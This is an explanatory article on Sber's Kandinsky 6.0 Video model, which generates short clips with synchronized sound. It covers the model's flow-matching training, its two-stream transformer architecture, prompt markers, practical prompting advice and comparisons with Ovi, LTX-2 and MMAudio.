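# Kandinsky 6.0 Video: Sber's open model for generating video with sound

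## What Sber released, and the ideas needed to follow it

Kandinsky 6.0 Video is a pair of models that generate video clips with sound. A user types a description of a scene, or supplies a picture for the first frame, and gets up to five seconds of video with speech, music and sound effects that fit what happens on screen. Sber, the group around the state-controlled Russian bank Sberbank, released the models on 6 October 2026. Sber's Kandinsky team, which signs its technical reports as Kandinsky Lab, developed them. The team has published Kandinsky image generators since 2022 and video generators since 2023.

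The smaller model, Lite, has 3 billion parameters and the larger, Pro, has 29 billion. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. More of them usually improve the output but require more memory and time. Both models generate clips in SD (864×480 pixels in landscape format) with 44 kHz sound, and a separate model can then enlarge the picture to Full HD (1920×1080). *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), the technical report by the developers, Kandinsky Lab, gives the fullest account of how the system works and has the same date as the release.

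Sber offers the models through two channels. Users of GigaChat, its conversational assistant, can make clips with sound free of charge, according to CNews' *Пользователи «ГигаЧата» теперь могут создавать видео со звуком* (2026). When the previous Kandinsky arrived in GigaChat in November 2025, people could reach the assistant through Telegram, the Max messenger, the giga.chat website and an Android app (www1.ru, 2025). Developers can download the code and the weights (the trained values of the parameters) from GitHub and Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence and run the models without going through Sber. The release also includes integration with diffusers, a widely used software library for running such models. In the longer text of the announcement, published as VSE42.RU's *Пользователи ГигаЧата теперь могут создавать видео со звуком* (2026), Sber also promised support in ComfyUI,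 SGLang and several other tools. Sber did not specify there whether Lite or Pro handles requests in GigaChat, so a clip from the assistant is weak evidence about either model.

### From added sound to joint generation

The Kandinsky family gained sound in December 2024 with the release of Kandinsky 4.0, which included a model that made video from text and a separate one that produced a soundtrack for a finished video. The project page *Kandinsky 4.0* (2024), from a team under Denis Dimitrov, describes how the soundtrack was made. A model that handles both images and language first turned the frames and the text into numerical descriptions. A generator that the team had adapted from Riffusion, a music model, used these to produce a spectrogram, which is a chart of how strongly each frequency sounds at each moment. A standard algorithm, Griffin-Lim, then converted the spectrogram into a waveform.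 The sound could adapt to the picture but not the reverse, because the video was already finished.

Kandinsky 5.0 followed in November 2025, with a 2-billion-parameter Video Lite and a 19-billion-parameter Video Pro. Both made silent clips of up to ten seconds. According to Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), they were the first Kandinsky models to use flow matching, the training method explained below.

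Version 6.0 starts from those video networks, adds a newly trained part for sound, and generates video and sound together. Human judges clearly preferred Pro's picture to its predecessor's, but results against other companies' models were mixed. The clips are also shorter than before. The developers trained the joint model on at most 121 frames, or five seconds at about 24 frames per second, and they list this limit among the model's shortcomings. www1.ru described the Kandinsky 5.0 clips in GigaChat as five seconds long too, so people who used only GigaChat saw no reduction. Sber told CNews that it plans to raise the limit eventually. Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reports that Sber had presented a successor, Kandinsky 6.5, by 26 November.

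Sber also calls Kandinsky the first Russian neural network able to create video with synchronized sound. The claim rests on Sber's word. CNews credits its story to Sberbank's representatives, VSE42.RU marked the text as advertising by the bank, and Sber offered no survey of other Russian models. But *Kandinsky 4.0* had already described a sound model modified specifically to improve synchronization with video, so someone willing to run two programs in a row could get a Russian-made clip with matching sound almost two years before Kandinsky 6.0. The claim is easier to accept if it means a single model that generates video and sound together.

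### How a clip comes out of noise

One of the sample clips in the *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* report shows a gloved hand driving a nail into a wooden plank with a claw hammer, in a sunlit forest. Wood chips fly at each strike. This simple scene is enough to explain every idea the rest of the account relies on.

The first difficulty is the amount of data. Each frame has 864 × 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and there are 121 frames, so the picture takes about 150 million numbers. Five seconds of sound at 44 kHz add about 220,000 more. Most of this is redundant, because the plank and the trees look nearly the same from one frame to the next. An autoencoder exploits this redundancy with an encoder, which compresses the video into a much smaller array of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which restores the video from the latent. Training adjusts both until the restored video closely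 resembles the original.

Along the time axis, the video latent has 31 frames for the clip's 121:

$$\frac{121-1}{4}+1=31$$

The first frame of the clip gets its own latent frame, and each later group of four frames shares one. A shared latent frame spans about a sixth of a second, long enough for a hammer to come down and hit. It has to encode the exact frame of contact, or the decoder cannot restore that timing. A second autoencoder compresses the sound in a similar way. The model generates only latents, which the decoders convert to pixels and sound waves at the end.

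Kandinsky does not draw the hammer scene frame by frame. Generation begins with a latent full of random numbers, and a network changes all of them at once, a little at a time, until they form a latent that decodes into a hammer scene. Flow matching is a way to train a network for this job. Take the latent $x_0$ of a real clip of hammering, and an array $\varepsilon$ of the same shape that contains only random noise. Then mix them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

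$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the real clip, at $t=1$ it is pure noise, and in between it moves along a straight line from one to the other. The velocity along that line, meaning the change in $x_t$ per unit of $t$, is the same at every point: $\varepsilon-x_0$. The network $v_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the text description $c$. Its task is to predict the velocity, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction, averaged over many clips, many noise arrays and many values of $t$:

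$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\big\rVert^2$$

The network isn't told which part of the mixture is clip and which is noise, so it can predict well only if its parameters reflect what hammers, nails and planks look like and how they move. The developers state that they used flow matching with a mean squared error throughout the main training. They give the formula only for the upscaler, where a degraded and noisy copy of the video replaces $\varepsilon$.

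To generate a clip, one runs the line backwards. Start at $t=1$ with fresh noise, ask the network for the velocity, and take a small step of size $\Delta t$ against it:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Delta t\;v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

For example, if a latent is a single number whose real value is 2, and the noise is −1, the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting the velocity from the noise gives −1 − (−3) = 2, the real value, in one step.

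Generation takes many steps because the velocity cannot be determined from pure noise at the start. The noise is compatible with every possible hammer clip, whether the blow falls early or late, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over all of them, a blur with the hammer faintly in every position. After one small step, the mixture fits some of these clips slightly better than others, so the next average covers fewer possibilities and is a little sharper. Further steps gradually fix when the blow falls. The full Pro model makes 100 passes through the network for a single clip, which is why later stages of the work went into reducing that number.

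Even so, the developers call Kandinsky 6.0 Video a family of diffusion models. Diffusion is the older method of generating from noise, and people in the field commonly use its name for both kinds of model.

The network that predicts the velocity is a diffusion transformer. A transformer works on a list of tokens, each of which is a row of numbers. In Kandinsky, one video token covers a patch of two by two cells in one latent frame. One token might hold the hammer's head during a given sixth of a second, and another the nail below it. The right place for the hammer depends on where the nail is and where the hammer was a moment earlier, so the network uses attention layers to move information between tokens.

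From every token $i$ the layer computes three rows of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the others, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query and $o_i$ is what token $i$ receives. The weights for each token add up to one, and the largest go to the tokens whose keys best match its query. Training shapes the queries and keys so that useful matches score high. The token with the hammer's head can then draw heavily on the token with the nail and on its own neighbours in time, which keeps the swing continuous and aimed at the nail. The formula gives the same result whatever the order of the tokens, so the developers mark each video token with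 its place in the frame sequence and each audio token with its place in time.

A self-attention layer takes its queries, keys and values from tokens of one kind. A cross-attention layer takes its queries from one kind of token and its keys and values from another. The prompt affects the video through cross-attention. Video tokens supply the queries and the prompt's words supply the keys and values, so "metal" and "forest" can influence the patches they concern.

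Kandinsky 6.0 Video also uses cross-attention to link video and sound, and the whole design depends on this link. The network has two streams, one for video tokens and one for audio tokens, and each of its blocks contains cross-attention between them in both directions. At the instant of the blow, an audio token can draw on the video tokens that show steel meeting steel, and those video tokens can draw on the beginning of the clink. This cross-attention is the mechanism Sber is describing when it says, in the announcement that VSE42.RU printed, that the model "sees" and "hears" what it generates.

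### Why sound and picture together are harder

A model that generates only video can show the hammer landing at frame 30 or frame 70, and either clip is fine. A model that generates only sound can likewise put the clink anywhere. But when the two outputs are combined, most pairs are out of sync. If each model placed its event in one of the 121 frames at random, the two events would coincide in about one clip out of 121. The viewer has to hear the blow at the frame of contact, which lasts about 42 milliseconds, or some 1,800 audio samples. Three blows need three clinks at the right intervals.

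Besides being well timed, the sound has to match its source, so a hammer hitting a nail must sound like metal. The sample's prompt describes "loud metallic clinks and heavy resonant thuds" with faint birdsong behind them, so the hammering has to sound close to the camera and the birds far away. The developers also want the sound to match the emotion on screen. This matters most when a character is speaking, because someone who looks terrified should not sound like a newsreader.

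The *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* report shows a row of frames from the hammer clip above the waveform of its soundtrack. The developers say that in sample clips like this one, the waveform spikes at the exact frames where impacts occur. They chose the samples themselves, so the clip is evidence that the model can match a sound to an impact, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so.

Adding sound to a finished video, as Kandinsky 4.0 did, is reasonable for hammering, because the contact is visible in the frames and the sound model only has to find it. It works less well for speech. Suppose the carpenter is to look up and say a particular sentence. In a silent clip, his lips have already moved before any voice exists, so the sound model must either speak the requested words over the wrong mouth movements or change the words to fit the mouth. When the lips and the voice are generated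 from noise together, each can still change to suit the other.

However, a network that already makes good pictures or good sound can get worse at it while learning to match the two. To preserve the quality of both during joint training, the developers trained the audio stream by itself before connecting it to a video stream that already worked.

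## Making a clip: prompts, starting images and settings

### Making a request in GigaChat

Making a clip in GigaChat takes a single request. CNews reported at the October launch that the user writes what should happen in the scene, or uploads a picture for the first frame, and adds a description of the sound. According to Sber's longer announcement, in VSE42.RU, the user can also select the picture quality in the input window before sending the request, and can ask for a clip without sound. For music, a phrase like "soundtrack for a chase" is enough. GigaChat has since received the successor model, Kandinsky 6.5, so a user in December 2026 may see more options.

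Sber lists three quality levels for GigaChat: SD, HD and Full HD. In *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, however, the developers describe only two modes, with these sizes in pixels:

| Frame shape | SD | Full HD |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 864×480 | 1920×1080 |
| Portrait | 480×864 | 1080×1920 |
| Square | 512×512 | 1080×1080 |

HD usually means 1280×720. GigaChat could produce that size by shrinking the Full HD picture, but Sber doesn't explain the middle setting in its announcement.

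Landscape is probably the safest shape for clips made with the open model. About 97% of the video samples in the main stage of joint training were 768×512, which is landscape if the developers put the width first, as they do for the output sizes. Only 0.3% were square. The network therefore learned to make portrait and square clips with sound from far fewer examples.

Sber recommends SD for speed, because Full HD adds the upscaling step. Repeating an SD request in Full HD will probably produce a different clip, perhaps a worse one, because each generation starts from fresh noise. People who run the open model can avoid this by upscaling the SD clip they like.

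Clips are limited to five seconds at every quality level. The sound has a sampling rate of 44 kHz, which Sber calls the standard for most streaming services. A digital recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, here 22 kHz, which is slightly above the highest pitch people can hear. Sber also promises sound without hiss, but a high sampling rate doesn't prevent hiss.

According to the same announcement, the model looks for references when a request names something it cannot depict, such as a new character from popular culture, so users can get clips of things that appeared only after training. This is probably a feature of the GigaChat service and not of the network itself, because the developers say the network takes text and at most one starting image, and they list further conditioning on reference material as future work. Someone who runs the downloaded weights will probably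 have to find a suitable picture and supply it as the starting image.

### The prompt format of the open model

GigaChat users can write prompts in ordinary sentences. The open model has its own prompt format, which the developers used in training and in their published samples. The prompt starts with a visual description, followed by an audio description between the markers `<AUDCAP>` and `<ENDAUDCAP>`. If someone speaks, the exact words go between `<S>` and `<E>`. Sber doesn't mention these markers to GigaChat users, so the service presumably adds them itself.

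One sample in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* shows an astronaut on an alien planet, and its prompt contains every part of the format. The visual description opens with the style, "3D animated", and the astronaut's "bulky white spacesuit". It places the astronaut among glowing purple crystals, with two distant planets in the sky. The actions come next, in the order they should happen. The astronaut walks, turns to the camera and speaks in awe.

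The spoken line follows directly:

`<S>I have definitely never seen anything like this on Earth.<E>`

The instruction to speak in awe stays outside the markers because the astronaut shouldn't say it aloud. The developers put the same markers around speech transcripts in the training captions, so the network was trained on many examples of marked words paired with a voice speaking them.

The audio description begins with "soft, muffled footsteps on dusty alien soil", which have to match the timing of the astronaut's steps in the visual part. The gentle hum with chimes and the quiet film score don't need exact timing because they have no visible source. The developers don't describe the astronaut's voice in this prompt, but they do describe voices in the audio part of other samples. They request "a clear, sweet, enthusiastic young voice" for a girl who wants to become a doctor and "a loud triumphant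 shout" for a pirate captain who sights land.

A scene without speech needs no speech markers. In the hammer sample, the prompt goes straight from the flying wood chips to the audio description, where the developers tie the clinks and thuds to each strike. A version of that scene with a speaking carpenter could look like this:

```
A carpenter in a sunlit forest drives a nail into a plank
with one blow of a claw hammer, looks up at the camera
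and says with relief: <S>That was the last nail.<E>
<AUDCAP> A loud metallic clink at the blow, a tired male
voice close to the camera, faint birdsong far away.
<ENDAUDCAP>
```

It is better to include an audio description, even for a simple scene. All 2,984 clips that the developers used for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, had one.

Detailed prompts are also closer to the training data than brief ones. The developers wrote each caption at four levels of detail and used the longest version 70% of the time and the shortest 5%. Two text encoders convert the prompt into numbers for the network. The main one accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the other, CLIP, accepts only 77, or around fifty English words. It therefore makes sense to put the main subject and action near the start of a long prompt.

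The prompt can be in Russian or English. The developers captioned the image and video data in both languages, and during reinforcement learning they gave the model each prompt in Russian or English with equal probability, so Russian speakers have little reason to translate a scene description. There is less evidence about how well the model speaks Russian. One of the developers' speech tests used the Harvard sentences, a standard set of English test phrases, and they published no separate results for Russian. All the sample prompts they printed are in English. It may help to listen to several attempts at a Russian line before relying on the model for it.

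### How much speech fits into five seconds

A common pace for English speech is about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. If the clip lasts $T$ seconds, the characters are silent for $a$ of them, and they speak at $r$ words a second, the number of words that fit is

$$N=r\,(T-a)$$

With $T=5$ and no pause at all, this gives 12.5 words. Most scenes need some silence, for a character to turn around or simply because a line that starts on the first frame sounds cut off. Leaving one second free gives $2.5\times(5-1)=10$ words. The result depends on the pace:

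| Pace | Words in 5 seconds | Words with 1 second of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 120 words a minute | 10 | 8 |
| Ordinary, 150 words a minute | 12 | 10 |
| Fast, 180 words a minute | 15 | 12 |

The developers' samples stay within this range. Five of the seven printed examples include speech, with lines of 2, 5, 9, 10 and 10 words. The astronaut speaks one of the ten-word lines, which takes four seconds at an ordinary pace and leaves one second for the walk and the turn to the camera. Someone speaking in awe may well talk more slowly, and at 120 words a minute the line would fill the whole clip. Ten words is therefore a sensible maximum when anything else has to happen, and fewer are safer. A longer line will probably come out rushed or cut short.

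Characters in a dialogue have to share the same few seconds. If two characters pause for a total of one second, each can say about five words, which is enough for a short question and its answer.

For Russian, syllables are a better measure than words, because Russian has no articles and its words tend to be longer. The astronaut's line has 10 words and 16 syllables in English, so speaking it in four seconds means four syllables a second. A Russian version, «Я точно никогда не видел такого на Земле», has 8 words but 15 syllables, and takes 3.75 seconds at the same pace. A line in either language can have about 16 syllables if one second is left for silence.

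### Starting from text or from a picture

A text prompt is enough when the subject's exact appearance doesn't matter, for example when any astronaut will do. A starting image is more useful when the clip has to match a particular product, drawing or room. The image becomes the first frame, so the user doesn't have to describe every visible detail and hope the model gets it right.

The prompt still matters when a clip uses a starting image. The developers paired each training picture with a caption describing both the frame and what should happen next, including the sound. A good prompt therefore briefly identifies what is in the picture, then gives the action, any speech and the sounds. It can also name a camera movement, because the developers used camera-motion labels when they wrote these captions.

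The developers also filtered the pictures themselves, and their criteria suggest what to look for in a starting image. A model that interprets images checked that each frame showed the beginning of an action or a pause in it, not its peak. The main object had to be clearly visible and whole, and the frame could not be empty or part of a transition. Other filters measured sharpness, exposure and visible defects. This left 116,000 pictures.

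For the hammer scene, a good picture would show the hammer resting beside the nail or raised and still, with the tool and the plank fully in view. A photograph taken in mid-swing is a worse choice because the hammer is probably blurred and a single frame doesn't show whether it is on its way down or bouncing back up. If a close-up cuts off the handle, the model has to invent the missing part as soon as the hammer moves. This advice is an inference from the developers' criteria for training data, as they did not publish a test comparing users' good and bad pictures.

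The shape of the starting image also matters. In the training stage that introduced starting images, 99.9% of the video samples were in the 768×512 format, and none were square. If that format is landscape, as it seems to be, an upright phone photo is an unusual input for the model. It may still work, but a landscape version of the same photo, if there is one, is the better one to try first.

A starting image can also extend a video past the five-second limit. The user can save the last frame of one clip, use it as the first frame of the next and join the two in a video editor. The picture continues across the join, but the sound does not, because the second generation receives a still image and no audio. A melody will break off, and a speaker's voice may change. Ending the first clip on a pause and adding continuous music afterwards can help. The pause also provides a starting frame of the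 kind the developers selected for training.

### What changed with Kandinsky 6.5

Sber presented Kandinsky 6.5 at its AI Journey conference in late November 2026. The new video model accepts several pictures in one request and combines the people, objects and places in them into a single scene, according to CNews' *«Сбер» представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* (2026). An advertiser could upload photographs of a presenter, a product and a shop interior, and get a clip of the presenter showing the product in that shop. With Kandinsky 6.0, the user would first have to combine all three in one picture and use it as the starting image.

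The user can choose the clip's last frame as well as its first, and the model fills in the action between them. *Сбер представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* (Dinkelaker, 2026), a fuller version of Sber's text published as advertising for the bank, suggests showing a product before and after use, or linking several clips into a story by making the last frame of one the first frame of the next. Users can combine the options, for example by setting the first and last frames and adding a character who appears only in the middle.

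The maximum length doubled to ten seconds, the same as for the silent clips of Kandinsky 5.0. That is enough for about 22 words of English at an ordinary pace, with one second of silence. The user chooses the length and the resolution, which now goes up to 2K. Sber credits its SR models with raising clips to 2K in GigaChat, so the higher resolution comes at least partly from a new upscaler, Kandinsky SR 2.0. Sber also reports noticeably better speech, music and sound effects, but published no measurements with the claim. The video model has its own tab in GigaChat.

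Sber has not announced an open release of the 6.5 video model's weights. In the November text that Dinkelaker published, the bank describes only the SR 2.0 upscalers as openly available. CNews reported on 30 November that the Kandinsky team had also opened KVAE 3.0, a family of components for building networks that generate video and sound. Neither release includes the model that generates the clips. Sber advertised the open release of Kandinsky 6.0 Video prominently in October, so it would probably have mentioned releasing the 6.5 weights too. As of early December 2026, users need GigaChat to make ten-second clips or use several reference pictures, and they still need version 6.0 to run a Kandinsky model with sound on their own hardware.

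## How the model generates picture and sound together

A request for the hammer scene as an SD clip in landscape format takes the same path through Lite and Pro. According to *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, the two models share one architecture and differ in size.

### From words, frames and sound to tokens

The main text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that handles both language and images. It turns each token of the prompt into 3,584 numbers that also reflect the words before it, so "nail" gets different numbers after "hammer" than after "finger". *Kandinsky 5.0* explains that, in the previous generation, the developers put each description inside a fixed instruction to describe the objects and background in detail, because the encoder had been trained on instructions.

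Before the streams use these rows, Pro passes them through four more transformer blocks and Lite passes them through two. Each stream has its own set of these blocks, so the audio stream can learn to emphasize "clinks" and the video stream "sunlit".

The other encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It condenses the description into a single row of 768 numbers. The model combines this summary with the signal that carries the current noise level to every block, so the summary influences the whole clip at once.

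The video latent comes from the autoencoder of HunyuanVideo, an open video model from Tencent. This autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, so an 864×480 frame becomes a grid of 108×60 cells with 16 numbers in each. With 31 latent frames for the clip's 121, the latent holds about 3.2 million numbers, against 150 million in the original video. The network then groups the cells two by two into tokens:

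$$31\times\frac{108}{2}\times\frac{60}{2}=31\times 54\times 30=50{,}220$$

Each token covers 16×16 pixels of the picture and starts as 64 numbers, 16 from each of its four cells. The network converts them into a row of 4,096 numbers in Pro and 1,792 in Lite.

The audio autoencoder comes from a system for adding sound to finished videos, which Cheng, Ishii and colleagues presented in *MMAudio* (2024). In the 44.1 kHz version, an algorithm first converts the waveform into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and about 86 columns per second. The encoder halves the number of columns and describes each remaining one with 40 numbers. Kandinsky's audio stream also takes 40 numbers per token, so these settings give the length of its soundtrack:

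$$\frac{121}{24}\ \text{seconds}\times 43.07\ \text{tokens per second}\approx 217$$

A clip therefore has more than 230 video tokens for every audio token. The developers gave the audio stream fewer parameters too, as these figures show:

| | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the video stream | 2 billion | 19 billion |
| Parameters in the audio stream | 0.6 billion | 5 billion |
| Parameters in the links between them | 0.4 billion | 5 billion |
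| Blocks in each stream | 32 | 60 |
| Numbers per video token | 1,792 | 4,096 |
| Numbers per audio token | 896 | 2,048 |

Audio tokens are half as wide as video tokens. A layer that maps a row of $d$ numbers to another row of $d$ numbers needs $d^2$ parameters, so halving the width cuts the layer's parameter count to a quarter. Pro's audio stream therefore has about a quarter as many parameters as its video stream, although both have 60 blocks.

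### What happens in one block

Every block has four layers in each stream, and the tokens pass through them in the same order 60 times in Pro and 32 times in Lite. None of the layers replaces a token. Each one computes a correction and adds it to the row of numbers $h$ that the token already has:

$$h\leftarrow h+g_t\,F\big(s_t\,\mathrm{norm}(h)+b_t\big)$$

Here $F$ is the layer, and $\mathrm{norm}$ brings the numbers to a standard size. The scale $s_t$, the shift $b_t$ and the gate $g_t$ depend on the noise level $t$, so a layer can work differently early in generation, when the latent is nearly all noise, and late, when only fine detail is missing. Each stream has its own noise-level signal because the developers trained the network on examples in which the video was noisier than the audio or the reverse.

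In the **self-attention** layer, all the video tokens exchange information with one another, and all the audio tokens do the same. In the audio stream, this lets the ring of one clink fade evenly into the next. Most of the comparisons between tokens happen in this layer. With 50,220 video tokens, each attention calculation covers about 2.5 billion pairs.

**Attention to the text.** Tokens in both streams attend to the encoded prompt in a separate layer. Kandinsky 4.0 instead joined text and picture tokens into one sequence, which slowed training considerably, according to *Kandinsky 5.0*. The separate layer also makes it easier to process videos of different lengths together.

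Cross-attention lets the video and audio tokens use information from each other. In each direction, the model compares 50,220 × 217, or about 11 million, pairs of tokens, less than half a percent of the number in the video's self-attention. But the links take up a lot of memory because they have to convert between rows of 4,096 and 2,048 numbers in every block. They account for about a sixth of Pro's parameters.

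The **feed-forward layer** processes each token alone. In Pro's video stream, it expands the token's row from 4,096 numbers to 16,384, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. Attention has already brought the token information from the hammer, the prompt and the clink, and this layer combines it. The layer's two weight matrices contain about 134 million parameters per block, or 8 billion over 60 blocks, which is more than two fifths of the video stream's parameters.

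After the last block, the network converts each video token back into 64 numbers and each audio token into 40. These are the predicted velocities for the next small step. Picture and sound can influence each other in every block at every step.

After the last step, the streams no longer interact. The video decoder restores 121 frames at 864×480 pixels. The audio decoder restores a spectrogram, which a trained network called a vocoder turns into a waveform. The spectrogram records how loud each frequency is but not how the individual waves line up, so the vocoder has to fill in their alignment. For Full HD, a separate upscaler with its own autoencoder then processes the frames.

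*Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025) offers some evidence of what the links between the streams learn. It presents a two-stream model from Character AI and maps the parts of the picture that the model's audio tokens draw on most. The maps highlight mouths for speech, drums for drumming and, for animal sounds, the part of the animal that makes them. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a network can learn to locate the source of a sound without labels that mark it.

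To find the blocks that matter most for synchronization, Kandinsky's developers disabled the cross-media input one block at a time and measured how badly sound and picture drifted apart. In Pro, they found an important zone in the last ten of the 60 blocks. In Lite, it is five blocks in the last third of the network. They used the result to adjust a later training stage but did not test whether a model with fewer cross-media links would work as well.

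### How tokens get their place in time

The clink has to draw on the video tokens from the moment of contact and not on those from a second earlier. The network marks positions with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query $q$ at position $p$ and a key $k$ at position $r$,

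$$(R_{\omega p}\,q)\cdot(R_{\omega r}\,k)=q\cdot R_{\omega(r-p)}\,k$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\omega$ sets its speed. Only the difference $r-p$ remains on the right-hand side. The match between two tokens thus depends on how far apart they are, and a pattern such as "the sound begins at the contact" works equally well early or late in the clip. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, so the fast ones register small distances and the slow ones large distances.

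Frame numbers alone would be a poor measure of time, because the training videos ran at 23 to 25 frames per second. Frame 120 comes 4.8 seconds into a video at 25 frames per second but 5 seconds into one at 24. The developers therefore correct the frame number $N$ for the frame rate $f$:

$$p=\frac{N}{f/24}=24\times\frac{N}{f}$$

Since $N/f$ is the time in seconds, $p$ measures time in twenty-fourths of a second at any frame rate. Frame 100 of a 25 fps video and frame 96 of a 24 fps video both occur at exactly four seconds, so both get position 96. Without the correction, late events in videos with higher frame rates would be off by up to a fifth of a second.

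Audio positions need to be on the same time scale as video positions. Ovi has 31 latent frames and 157 audio tokens for the same five seconds. If both were numbered one by one from zero, audio token 30, less than one second into the soundtrack, would have the same position as the last latent frame of the video. Low and colleagues multiply the audio positions by 31/157 to prevent this. Kandinsky has about seven audio tokens for each latent frame, and its developers index the tokens by their position in time.

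Correct positions probably account for only part of the synchronization. When Cheng and colleagues tested this in MMAudio, the automatically estimated misalignment between sound and picture was 0.483 seconds with matched scales, 0.496 with unmatched ones and 0.509 with no position marks.

Positions also have limited precision. An audio token lasts 23 milliseconds, but most of Kandinsky's latent frames span 167 milliseconds. Cheng and colleagues cite research that people can notice a misalignment of as little as 25 milliseconds. Position can match an audio token to the right latent frame, but the exact moment the hammer lands has to come from the content of the video tokens.

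The model also has to encode where each video token is on the screen. In Pro, each attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer, uses 128 numbers per token. For video, 32 of them encode time, 48 height and 48 width, while for audio all 128 encode time. Kandinsky keeps height and width in the links between the streams, so the match between a sound and a patch of the picture depends partly on where the patch is. LTX-2, a two-stream model from the company Lightricks, leaves height and width out of these links. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues explain in *LTX-2* (2026) that the links then match sound and picture mainly by timing. Neither team published a comparison of the two choices.

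### How a starting image enters

If the user supplies a photograph of the hammer resting beside the nail, the video autoencoder turns it into one latent frame. The model joins this frame to the noisy latent along the time axis, which adds 1,620 tokens, or about 3%. The photograph's frame needs no denoising. In every block, self-attention gives the noisy tokens access to it, so the video can reproduce details such as the grain of the plank or the shape of the handle.

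The network gets three signals that distinguish the photograph from the frames it should generate. A mask adds one number to each cell, 1 for the photograph and 0 for the rest. The photograph also has its own position in time. Finally, the model adds one learned row of numbers to the photograph's tokens and another to the noisy tokens. The developers call these rows Token Role Embeddings.

To find out what each signal contributes, the developers altered them in the trained model and generated clips:

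| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Role embeddings switched off | Clips changed only slightly |
| The part of the embeddings specific to each role amplified many times | A noticeable effect |
| Mask set to 1 everywhere | The model removed almost no noise |
| Mask set to 0 everywhere | The model still produced a video, with defects mainly in the first latent frame |
| Photograph moved to a later position in time | The photograph guided that later part of the video |

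The developers conclude that position is the main mechanism tying the picture to a place in the clip. The mask separates the finished frame from the unfinished ones, and the role embeddings mostly duplicate the other signals. The last row of the table supports the conclusion about position well, because the picture's influence moved with its position. But the mask is just as necessary for producing a clip at all. Setting the mask to 1 everywhere marks every frame as finished, which probably explains why the noise stayed.

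The developers describe the test results in words, without giving measurements or the number of clips. They also point out that changing a trained model cannot show how useful the role embeddings were during training. Showing that would require training another model without them.

The result for position suggests that someone could try editing the open code to place a picture in the middle or at the end of a clip. Kandinsky 6.0 has no built-in mode for this, and the developers did not report how good these clips looked.

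### Adding the sound afterwards

MMAudio takes a finished video and generates only the sound. Its largest version has about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the 10 billion that the audio stream and links add to the video stream in Kandinsky's Pro version. It takes two seconds to generate sound for an eight-second clip on an H100, a data-centre graphics card from Nvidia. MMAudio also works with real footage, and a user who likes a silent clip can try several soundtracks without changing the picture.

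As with Kandinsky 4.0, the main drawback is that the sound can't affect the picture. HaCohen and colleagues argue that each has to influence the other, because speech largely determines how lips move, while the room on screen determines how a voice echoes. A sound model also depends on cues in the finished video. If the hammer's contact with the nail is blurred or hidden, the model has to guess when the clink should occur.

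Generated videos may be particularly hard to synchronize with sound. Cheng and colleagues estimated that audio from MMAudio's largest version was misaligned by 0.44 seconds on real videos and 0.77 seconds on videos from Movie Gen, Meta's video generator. They note that the generated videos had overly smooth textures and slow motion. The two sets also showed different scenes, so the gap can't be attributed to generation alone.

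MMAudio's clearest weakness is speech, which it produces as unintelligible mumbling. Its developers designed it for sound effects and background noise, so this is weak evidence against the general approach of adding speech after the video is made. Low and colleagues mention another system, DeepAudio-V1, that generates synchronized speech for finished videos.

Attention may not be precise enough to synchronize Kandinsky's sound with its picture. MMAudio's sound, picture and text tokens also exchange information through attention, but Cheng and colleagues found that this was too imprecise for exact timing. They added a module that gives each audio token features from the matching moment of the video, taken from a network trained to detect out-of-sync sound. Without these features, the estimated misalignment rose from 0.483 to 0.973 seconds.

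Kandinsky relies on attention to time the sound to the picture. This is easier in some ways for Kandinsky than for MMAudio, whose attention works with only eight pictures per second, described by CLIP, which is better at recognizing objects than at following motion. In every block, Kandinsky's audio tokens draw on a video stream that is itself generating the motion. MMAudio's result shows that attention between sound and picture doesn't guarantee good timing, but it doesn't show that Kandinsky needs an extra module.

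### Other models with two streams

Kandinsky's developers describe their network as similar to Ovi and LTX-2. All three models compress video and sound with separate autoencoders, start from an existing video model, and connect the two streams in both directions in every block. LTX-2 also has its four layers in the same order as Kandinsky. Kandinsky uses the same prompt markers for speech and sound descriptions as Ovi, which came out a year before Kandinsky 6.0.

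| | Ovi | LTX-2 | Kandinsky 6.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video stream, parameters | 5 billion | 14 billion | 19 billion |
| Audio stream, parameters | 5 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Sampling rate of the sound | 16 kHz | 24 kHz | 44 kHz |
| Longest clip | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |

Giving both streams the same number of blocks is practical because each block then has a partner in the other stream. Low and colleagues describe the difficulty of matching unequal streams in UniVerse-1, an earlier model built by joining existing video and music generators of different depths. Its developers had to insert extra blocks into the shallower generator and add a training objective to keep the quality from falling.

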